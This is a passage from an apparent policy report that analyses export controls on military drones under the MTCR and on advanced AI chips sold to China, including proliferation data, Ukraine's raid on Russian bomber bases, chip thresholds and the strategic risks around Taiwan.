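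### A missile rule applied to aircraft

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and later extended it to cover missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. It now has 35 members. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it is voluntary, and each member enforces the guidelines through its own laws.

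The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes the regime's two categories. Category I covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, approve them only on rare occasions, and never export a factory for making them. Members have more freedom to sell items in Category II, which includes other missiles and drones that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever they carry, and many components.

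Drones came under the regime because in 1987 they resembled missiles. Most were targets for testing weapons or flew short surveillance missions, and many never came back. The American MQ-9 Reaper is much more like an aeroplane. It can stay up for over a day, returns to base, and can carry about 1,700 kilograms, which puts it well inside Category I even when unarmed. The regime exempts aircraft with a pilot on board, so Washington could sell F-16 fighters to a country but have to refuse it Reapers.

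### The sellers who stepped in

The United States limited its exports of armed drones for about 19 years, from the first armed Predator in 2001 to a change of policy in 2020. Britain got armed American drones in 2007 and France in 2019, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). At first, buyers had few other suppliers. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, which argued for restraint, noted that only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had built advanced armed drones of their own, and that even France and Italy had failed.

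The Obama administration turned down requests from Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq for armed or advanced unarmed drones, and all three then bought armed ones from China (Good Authority, 2018). By 2017 China had reportedly supplied ten countries, including Egypt, Nigeria, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia (Horowitz, 2017). China isn't a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), but it says that it follows the guidelines and that its export models fall just below the Category I limits.

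In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tracked which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Some motives were threats such as terrorism, and another was prestige, since states that wanted higher status were more likely to pursue the technology. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek armed drones and to get them, which the researchers attribute to China's arrival as a seller.

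Their article for a wider audience, Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, gives the underlying numbers. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Eighteen more countries got them by 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Nine of the 11 were not democracies. Over the same years, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

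Only three countries owned armed drones before 2011, so the finding that regime type made no difference in the early period rests on very few acquisitions. The later pattern is more convincing because the list of China's customers shows how it arose. It also suggests that American restraint affected which countries got armed drones more than how many got them.

Turkey, an MTCR member, then overtook China without breaking any rule. Its Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I limit. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. In *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025), Tank attributes Turkey's success to fast delivery,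 low prices, a good combat record and lax export conditions.

Israel sells the most loitering munitions, which circle an area and then dive onto a target, according to JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*. Iran has supplied attack drones to Russia, Hezbollah and the Houthis in Yemen. The war in Ukraine has since changed the market again. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, reports that the United States and Iran now account for 86 per cent of military drone exports.

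Buyers use these weapons quickly. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones and loitering munitions to destroy Armenian tanks, artillery and Soviet-era air defences in 2020. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz) found that countries with armed drone programmes later suffered significantly less terrorism. But *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that drones have made civil wars longer, deadlier, easier to start and harder to end. Both can be true, since a government may protect its capital from bombings while its war in the provinces lasts longer.

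### How Washington loosened the rule

The MTCR works by consensus, so the United States could not change its guidelines alone. Starting in 2017, the United States proposed looser export controls for slower drones. When it failed to win agreement, it began to reinterpret the guidelines for its own exports.

| Date | Change in American policy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Written conditions for sales, including lawful use by the buyer | To clarify when exports were possible |
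| April 2018 | Makers may sell some drones directly to foreign governments; drones with laser target designators count as unarmed | Foreign competition, help for allies |
| July 2020 | Category I drones slower than 800 km/h treated as Category II | Foreign competition; such drones mainly do surveillance and civilian work |
| September 2025 | Officials review drone exports as they review fighter aircraft | Faster sales, competition with Turkey and China |
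| January 2026 | No licence for civilian drones with under an hour's endurance going to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement | Similar drones widely available abroad |
| August 2026 | No licence for many civilian drones with under three hours' endurance, to most destinations | To concentrate on drones that pose a greater security risk |

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. The 2025 change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, according to *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025). An American official said the change would make the United States "the premier drone provider" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). But Washington was still withholding large drones from Ukraine because it feared Russia would capture the technology.

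The 800 km/h limit separates a Reaper from most cruise missiles, but speed is a poor guide to how states now use drones. Iran's Shahed-136 flies at less than 200 km/h but is used like a cruise missile. It carries about 50 kilograms of explosive well over 1,000 kilometres and destroys itself on the target.

### Cheap drones from civilian parts

The Shahed falls within MTCR Category II, though Iran is not a member, but small quadcopters fall below every MTCR limit. The Chinese company DJI dominates the commercial drone market and opposes military use of its drones, but Ukraine keeps adapting DJI's Mavic models for combat, as the Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) describes. Both sides in Ukraine also build first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset. Their motors, cameras, batteries and flight controllers come from the hobby trade.

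The Wassenaar Arrangement covered some civilian drones. Until 2026, American rules based on its list restricted any drone that could fly for 30 minutes and stay stable in gusts of 46 kilometres an hour, which many camera drones can do. The threshold had fallen below L, the Stanford computer study's term for the performance that anyone could buy regardless of controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) more or less concedes this, noting that capabilities that once gave a military advantage are now found in cheap consumer goods and that controls "have not kept pace".

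These drones are also getting more autonomous. An FPV drone normally depends on a radio link, which the defender can jam. Software that recognises a target can steer the drone over the last few hundred metres after the link fails. A spool of fibre-optic cable also gets around jamming, without any AI. The software runs on small commercial processors, so export officials have little to single out. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, concludes that existing regimes cover only parts of the threat and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

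### Ukraine's raid on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bases that housed part of Russia's nuclear force. Its security service had smuggled small attack drones into Russia over several months and placed them in containers near the airfields. StratNews Global gives Ukraine's figures of 117 drones and four bases, one of them in Siberia, thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Operators in Ukraine launched and steered the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. The security service said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to finish the route.

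Ukraine had a conventional reason to attack the bombers. Russia used them to launch missiles at Ukrainian cities, and had sent 472 drones against Ukraine the night before the raid, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. The raid had taken more than 18 months to plan, so it was not a reply to that drone attack.

Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Russia admitted only that "several aircraft" had caught fire (Burke, *Russia says Ukraine targeted airfields in drone strikes*, 2025). American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about ten destroyed (Reuters, *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute used available imagery to count 12 destroyed bombers, eight Tu-95s and four Tu-22s (Reuters, *How Ukraine pulled off an audacious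 attack deep inside Russia*, 2025). Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports 22 independently confirmed hits.

The share of Russia's nuclear force that was lost depends on what is counted. SIPRI refers to about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, as part of the reported 41 aircraft. But Missile Matters notes that Russia counted only 60 to 70 bombers, Tu-95s and Tu-160s, as strategic delivery vehicles under New START, and that they made up about a tenth of its total. If Bronk is right, Russia lost 11 to 13 per cent of those bombers, or a little over 1 per cent of the missiles and bombers that could strike the United States. Russia cannot replace the Tu-95s, because production ended decades ago, but the loss barely affected its ability to retaliate.

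Many people feared a nuclear response, which Russia's published doctrine allows after a conventional attack that undermines its nuclear forces. A similar clause was already in the 2020 version, although Responsible Statecraft presented it as a result of the 2024 revision. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Moscow would have to respond, and it did so with conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. EurAsian Times' *Nuclear Attack On Ukraine* describes Russian military bloggers' dismay at this restraint.

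Analysts drew different lessons from the raid. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats it as a failure of deterrence, since Russia's warnings did not stop a state without nuclear weapons from attacking Russian nuclear forces. Starchak (2025) concludes that such attacks during a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Kyiv might wrongly infer that it could also safely attack missile bases or submarine facilities, which matter more to Russia's deterrent than bombers do.

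Starchak's conclusion fits what happened, but one raid is weak support for a general rule. The bombers were the smallest part of Russia's force, and Russia was using them in a conventional war. The attacker also had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If the United States had carried out the same raid during a crisis, Russia would have had to consider whether a disarming strike was under way. Chyba's question about whether ordinary use might look like preparation for a first strike applies strongly to such a raid.

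The raid also exposed a weakness in forces that stay in one place in peacetime. Small drones can damage parked aircraft, radars and perhaps missile trucks in their garrisons, though they can't sink a submarine at sea or break open a silo. A country with a handful of launchers at one or two bases has far more to fear from such attacks than Russia does. It might respond by moving its forces around more, which makes them safer, or by preparing to fire sooner.

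### Defences, dispersal and controls on parts

Russia dispersed its bombers after the raid and had to make major changes to its military logistics, according to SIPRI. Dispersal should help first-strike stability because a single raid would destroy fewer aircraft. In a crisis, however, an adversary might mistake a sudden dispersal for preparation to attack. Russia has also built shelters at some fighter bases near Ukraine. Sheltering the bomber fleet would take much longer, because a Tu-95 has a 50-metre wingspan. Massa, a nuclear strategist at the Atlantic Council, sees the raid as part of a long history of attacks on airfields and wants the American government to address the vulnerability of its own bases.

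Defences have done the most to counter drones. The TB2 destroyed many Russian vehicles early in the 2022 invasion, then largely disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. Ukraine usually reports shooting down or jamming most of the long-range drones Russia sends. But Russia can make up for these losses by sending more drones. Stopping 85 per cent of 472 drones, for example, would still let about 70 through. Firing expensive missiles at cheap drones is also costly, so Ukraine increasingly uses guns and interceptor drones instead.

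Controls on components have achieved less. The United States and the European Union restrict sales of engines, electronics and other drone parts to Iran and Russia. Since September 2023, China has required licences to export certain drone engines, lasers, thermal cameras and radio equipment, which gives it some power over both armies in Ukraine. These measures have probably raised costs and forced buyers to use middlemen, but they did not prevent Russia from launching 472 drones in one night in mid-2025. Russian factories need ordinary electronics that traders in many countries can supply.

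A narrower approach is to control only the few parts that are still hard to get. When the American government relaxed its rules in August 2026, it kept controls on drones that carry certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation systems, however short their flight time. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) explains that without these controls, a buyer could order a cheap drone just to remove its camera. On the same day, President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones and parts. The tariffs are meant to build up American production and do not stop the parts from reaching buyers elsewhere.

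Rules on use have so far been the weakest form of containment. In October 2016 the United States and more than 40 other countries signed a declaration on the export and use of armed drones, which CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) reproduces. China and Israel did not sign, and the declaration has no means of enforcement. Talks on autonomous weapons, which would cover the newer drones, have not produced a treaty.

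Drones may also calm some confrontations without any agreement. In experimental war games, military decision-makers favoured less aggressive responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone worth $130 million, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, calling it disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

### Influence lost and weapons delayed

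Critics of restraint say the United States gave up sales and influence without preventing anything. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an airpower think tank, argued that applying the MTCR to drones hurt the interests of both the United States and the regime, and that attempts to adjust it may have encouraged China to seek influence through drone sales. There is good evidence for part of this argument. China built defence relationships with American partners, and its customers face few conditions. The United States, by contrast, can withhold spare parts and ammunition, and at one point even France needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers.

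The sales that the United States lost through restraint are easy to exaggerate. It still sold few armed drones after it relaxed its export policy in 2020. A Reaper costs several times as much as Turkey's TB2, and many TB2 buyers could never have afforded one. Some richer buyers seem to have waited for American drones. By 2026 General Atomics had signed $12 billion of deals for the MQ-9B, a newer version of the Reaper, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*.

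Defenders of restraint can point out that few countries export drones in Category I. The Congressional Research Service names the United States, which sold them to four European allies, and cites reports of exports by China and the United Arab Emirates. The ban on exporting factories may have helped keep that list short, though cost and complexity would have limited exports to some extent anyway. The danger that first justified the limit, a drone carrying a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, looks modest, and RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played it down.

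Export restraint limited armed drones to a few countries for several years, but after about 2011 it mostly changed who supplied them. On balance, that benefit was too small to justify the influence lost. Stability between nuclear powers suffered little either way, because Reapers and TB2s are slow and fairly easy for a modern air-defence network to shoot down. The drones Ukraine used against Russia's bombers were too small for the MTCR to cover, and Ukraine did not need to import a finished weapon.

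The strongest remaining reason for caution is that looser treatment of drones could help justify looser treatment of conventionally armed missiles in the same category, as Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018. Members that want to sell such missiles could now cite the American example. Ballistic missiles of that size can carry a nuclear warhead and arrive within minutes.

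## Advanced AI chips: United States controls on China since 2022

The chips that train the largest AI models come from a handful of companies, whereas anyone can buy the parts for a small attack drone. Since October 2022 the United States has used its leverage over those companies to limit how much computing power China can get. This is the most ambitious attempt at prevention since CoCom, and so far no outside supplier has undercut it the way China and Turkey undercut American restraint on drones.

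### A few makers and many middlemen

Training a large AI model can take tens of thousands of chips working together for months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Almost all HBM comes from two South Korean firms and an American one.

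Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain for advanced AI chips. By comparison, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 makers.

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, but the chips then pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies in dozens of countries. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. The US government can watch the manufacturers closely, but following the chips after they leave the factory is much like following workstations in the 1990s.

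### What counts as a restricted chip

American rules score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. Since October 2023 the United States has restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, with lower limits for chips that have high performance for their area.

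The 2022 rule also set a threshold for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China until October 2023, when the US government removed that threshold, so slower links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but very fast memory. The fast memory made it good at running trained models, because generating an answer requires reading the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

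| Chip | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Position in China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.3 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1.0 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0, with more memory | Case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell generation) | About 2.5 | Not allowed |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | Chinese design, partly foreign components |

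Huawei's chip is well above the threshold, so the Stanford rule for computers would suggest that the threshold is already too low. But a weapons laboratory in the 1990s needed one supercomputer, whereas an AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips. Controls can still have an effect when China can make good chips but not enough of them.

### Four years of changing rules

The US rules of October 2022 restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. They also restricted Americans from working at Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The rules covered foreign-made chips that depended on American technology, including those made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own equipment exports in 2023, and the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024.

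In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied chip licensing worldwide. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, while more than 100 other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, would have faced caps. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, that it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026.

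Policy on sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, and in July it agreed to grant them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was needed to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The January 2026 rules required case-by-case review and testing in the United States, and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Washington was still allowing H200 sales on that basis in December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

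The newest rule covers chips that never enter China. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop firms getting around the controls on physical shipments. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, a small amount by current standards. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need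 licences to import any of the chips, unless the buyer has American headquarters.

Congress wants tighter chip controls. The controls were already in dispute when Trump met Xi Jinping in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Support for tightening them then grew after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. American prosecutors have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, took part in smuggling, which the company denies (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

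On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes three chip bills, which Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
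- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Lawmakers softened it before including it.

The House could vote on the package within days, and The Business Times reported on 9 December that it was on track to pass. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill.

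### How far China is behind

Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a set of chips in rated performance. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The full report by Epoch AI puts Huawei's 1.5 million chips at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million at 23 million.

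Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An Ascend 910C that was taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of these foreign parts in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese firms could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. China's foundry SMIC, which lacks ASML's best chipmaking machines, fits half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area, and China probably won't have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

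In August 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). A year later Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Satellite images offer another way to measure the gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used them to study Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power supply from the rooftop cooling units, then worked out which chips Huawei had been selling four months before each building opened. The site probably has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips in operation. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.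 Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site that month was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is a little over two years behind the American record, despite the 14-fold gap. The lag will probably grow, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028.

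China's total is less certain. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, but many sites are secret. Smuggling is even harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 chips were as powerful as an H100, together they had more computing power than Horinger has today.

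Renting foreign cloud computing gives China access to more computing power than smuggling chips does. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire output this year, though it measures capacity available to rent, not new chips. The 2027 forecast predates the November rule.

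The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. From 2023 to 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Chinese developers have found ways to get more out of limited computing power, and they can learn from published research and the outputs of American models. The chip shortage still affects them, however. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were playing down their chances of overtaking the United States.

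### What would have happened anyway

Before the controls took hold, China bought 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre products. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Without the controls, China's share might be closer to a tenth, or 2.3 million, because American technology firms now spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones. That is still more than two and a half times what Huawei will make. Leaving aside H200 sales, the controls have probably cut China's supply of new chips by at least half, though rented chips have made up part of the loss.

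Some of the shortfall is China's own choice. From the summer of 2025 Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Other causes predate the 2022 rules. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and the Dutch government had already withheld ASML's best machines from China. China's chip factories were also already weaker, and the software for its chips remains a handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

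It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese model development. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, provides the most direct evidence. Its founder said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. But Chinese firms are getting better at working with local hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

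Chinese models trailed American ones before 2022 too, so the controls cannot explain the whole seven-month lag. A fair guess is that they have delayed China's best models by a few months and its capacity to run those models for large numbers of users by a year or more. The effect may still be growing, because the early rules had large loopholes. Chinese firms could buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and Huawei was still using up foreign parts in 2026.

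### Lost sales, Chinese substitutes and rare earths

In the most careful study of the cost to American companies, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors found in 2024 that suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, or $857 million each on average, after the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. The suppliers also became less profitable, borrowed less from banks and employed fewer people. They dropped some Chinese customers that no rule covered, and the economists found no sign that they replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. But the study covered export controls on Chinese firms in general, and the fall in share prices reflects the losses investors expected, which may be larger than the companies' actual losses.

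Geopolitechs reports that Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and that its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter. Even so, Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing was $33.8 billion, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. A lost sale to China costs Nvidia little as long as buyers elsewhere want every advanced chip that TSMC can make, but it would cost more if the AI boom slowed.

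Huang's long-term argument is stronger. He warns that the controls give Huawei a protected market of Chinese developers, who will write software for its chips and eventually help it compete abroad. India's Param computers are a small precedent. But in 2015, seven years before these controls, China set a goal of making most of its own chips, and it would probably have subsidised Huawei anyway. The controls made the programme more urgent and gave private Chinese companies a reason to join. Huawei has decided to shelve its overseas sales, so the controls haven't produced a rival exporter so far.

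The greatest harm has come from China's control over the supply of rare earths and other critical metals. China mines about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and refines about 90 per cent. These metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted HBM, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three other metals with military uses. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs, and within weeks some car factories stopped work for lack of magnets. That October, ten days after Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, Beijing announced much wider rules. Trump and Xi then agreed to suspend the October rules and the blacklist extension for a year.

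If Lutnick's account of the H20 decision is right, this retaliation got China some chips. The Soviet Union never had similar power over CoCom's members. A government that restricts a rival's supplies therefore needs to know what the rival can restrict in return, and Washington seems to have underestimated China's ability to retaliate.

### Has China's military felt it?

The controls are mainly meant to slow China's military use of AI, but there is no public evidence that they have done so. China's armed forces publish little, and most of what is known comes from purchase records and research papers. In 2022 researchers at Georgetown University identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. Reuters later found that Chinese military institutes kept buying small batches of restricted Nvidia chips after the ban. In 2025 Reuters described military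 uses of DeepSeek's models, including a vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that can drive itself on support missions.

Armed forces need far fewer chips than AI companies do. A drone's targeting software needs only a small commercial processor, and a military that wants a language model can use one a civilian company has already trained. For larger jobs, such as searching satellite images for mobile missiles, the Chinese government could take over part of a site like Horinger. When chips are scarce, civilian users will probably run short before the military does.

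China's military also faces obstacles other than a shortage of chips. Van Hooft and colleagues rated AI as hard for armed forces to put to use. Little recent combat experience and a strict chain of command may hold China's forces back more than the chip shortage does.

Supporters of the controls reasonably reply that the most important military uses may be still to come. If AI agents eventually do most of the work of finding software flaws or designing weapons, a country that adds 25 times as much computing power could run many more of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That is plausible, since three million H200s would be over three times Huawei's output this year. The Council also claims that even if Huawei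 increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, under which a hundredfold increase on Huawei's output this year would be nearly four times what Nvidia makes now.

From this point of view, the worst feature of the policy is its inconsistency. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China. The remote-access rule closes one of those loopholes, but it fits oddly with the H200 policy. A cloud company can monitor a customer's activity and cut off its access in a crisis, but nobody can recall an H200 that is already in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a system for identifying cloud customers, which would at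 least show it how China uses the chips. If renting chips becomes too difficult while buying them remains possible, the United States will have given up the form of access it can best control.

### Taiwan and the risk of war

The Chinese government presents the controls as an attack on its economy. Responding to the three bills in July 2026, its embassy in Washington said that supply chains result from markets and business decisions, and that disrupting them "serves no one's interest" (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This appeal to free trade is weak because China itself restricts rare earths. Its complaint about containment is stronger, because most AI chips are used for civilian work and the controls cover the whole country. A few weeks before the 2022 rules, the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also said that the United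 States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, whereas the earlier aim had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

That aim fits poorly with strategic stability. If China fears that American AI could find its mobile missiles, it might build more warheads or adopt launch on warning, even if Horowitz is right to doubt that such tracking would work. China is building up its nuclear forces quickly, but commercial satellite images had shown its new missile silos by 2021, so the chip controls did not start the build-up.

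Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips there. Many Taiwanese call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield", because a war would cut China off from chips it needs. Critics say the US controls weaken this shield, because China has less to lose from a war if it can't buy TSMC's best chips, and destroying the factories would hurt the United States much more than China.

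The argument is sound, but the effect is probably small. China imported about $386 billion worth of chips in 2024, mostly ordinary ones that no rule restricts, and many came from Taiwan. In a war, China would lose the Taiwanese supply along with much of its other trade. Seizing the factories would not help it much, since they could not run for long without foreign parts, software and engineers. Beijing's claim to the island is far older than the chip industry, and China held its largest exercises around Taiwan in decades in August 2022, two months before the first rules.

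More worryingly, a state in Bas and Coe's model may attack because it expects to be weaker later, but only if the expected shift in power is larger than the cost of fighting. China could reason that its chances in a war over Taiwan will decline if the United States pulls further ahead in AI. But Bloomberg's economists have estimated that such a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, and AI has so far done nothing for either side's forces that would shift the balance by a comparable amount.

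This calculation depends on how much AI will change military power. If the change is modest, the controls bring little security and little danger. If computing power will decide wars, as some supporters believe, the controls bring much more security, but China also has a much stronger reason to act before the gap widens. Supporters who expect large benefits should therefore also expect larger risks, and should want some arrangement that makes waiting tolerable for China.

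Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is one such arrangement. It borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would let countries import the best chips if they regulated their largest AI projects under international inspection. A chip registry and random audits would help detect diversion. Because AI chips soon become outdated, a country that broke the rules would fall behind again once deliveries stopped, giving suppliers leverage that sellers of centrifuges never had. China might well see the offer as an attempt to lock in American dominance, as the Soviet Union saw the American nuclear plan of 1946. China would also have to trust Washington to keep supplying the chips, but American policy on the H20 alone changed twice within four months.

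## AI models: withheld releases, copied outputs and the export order of June 2026

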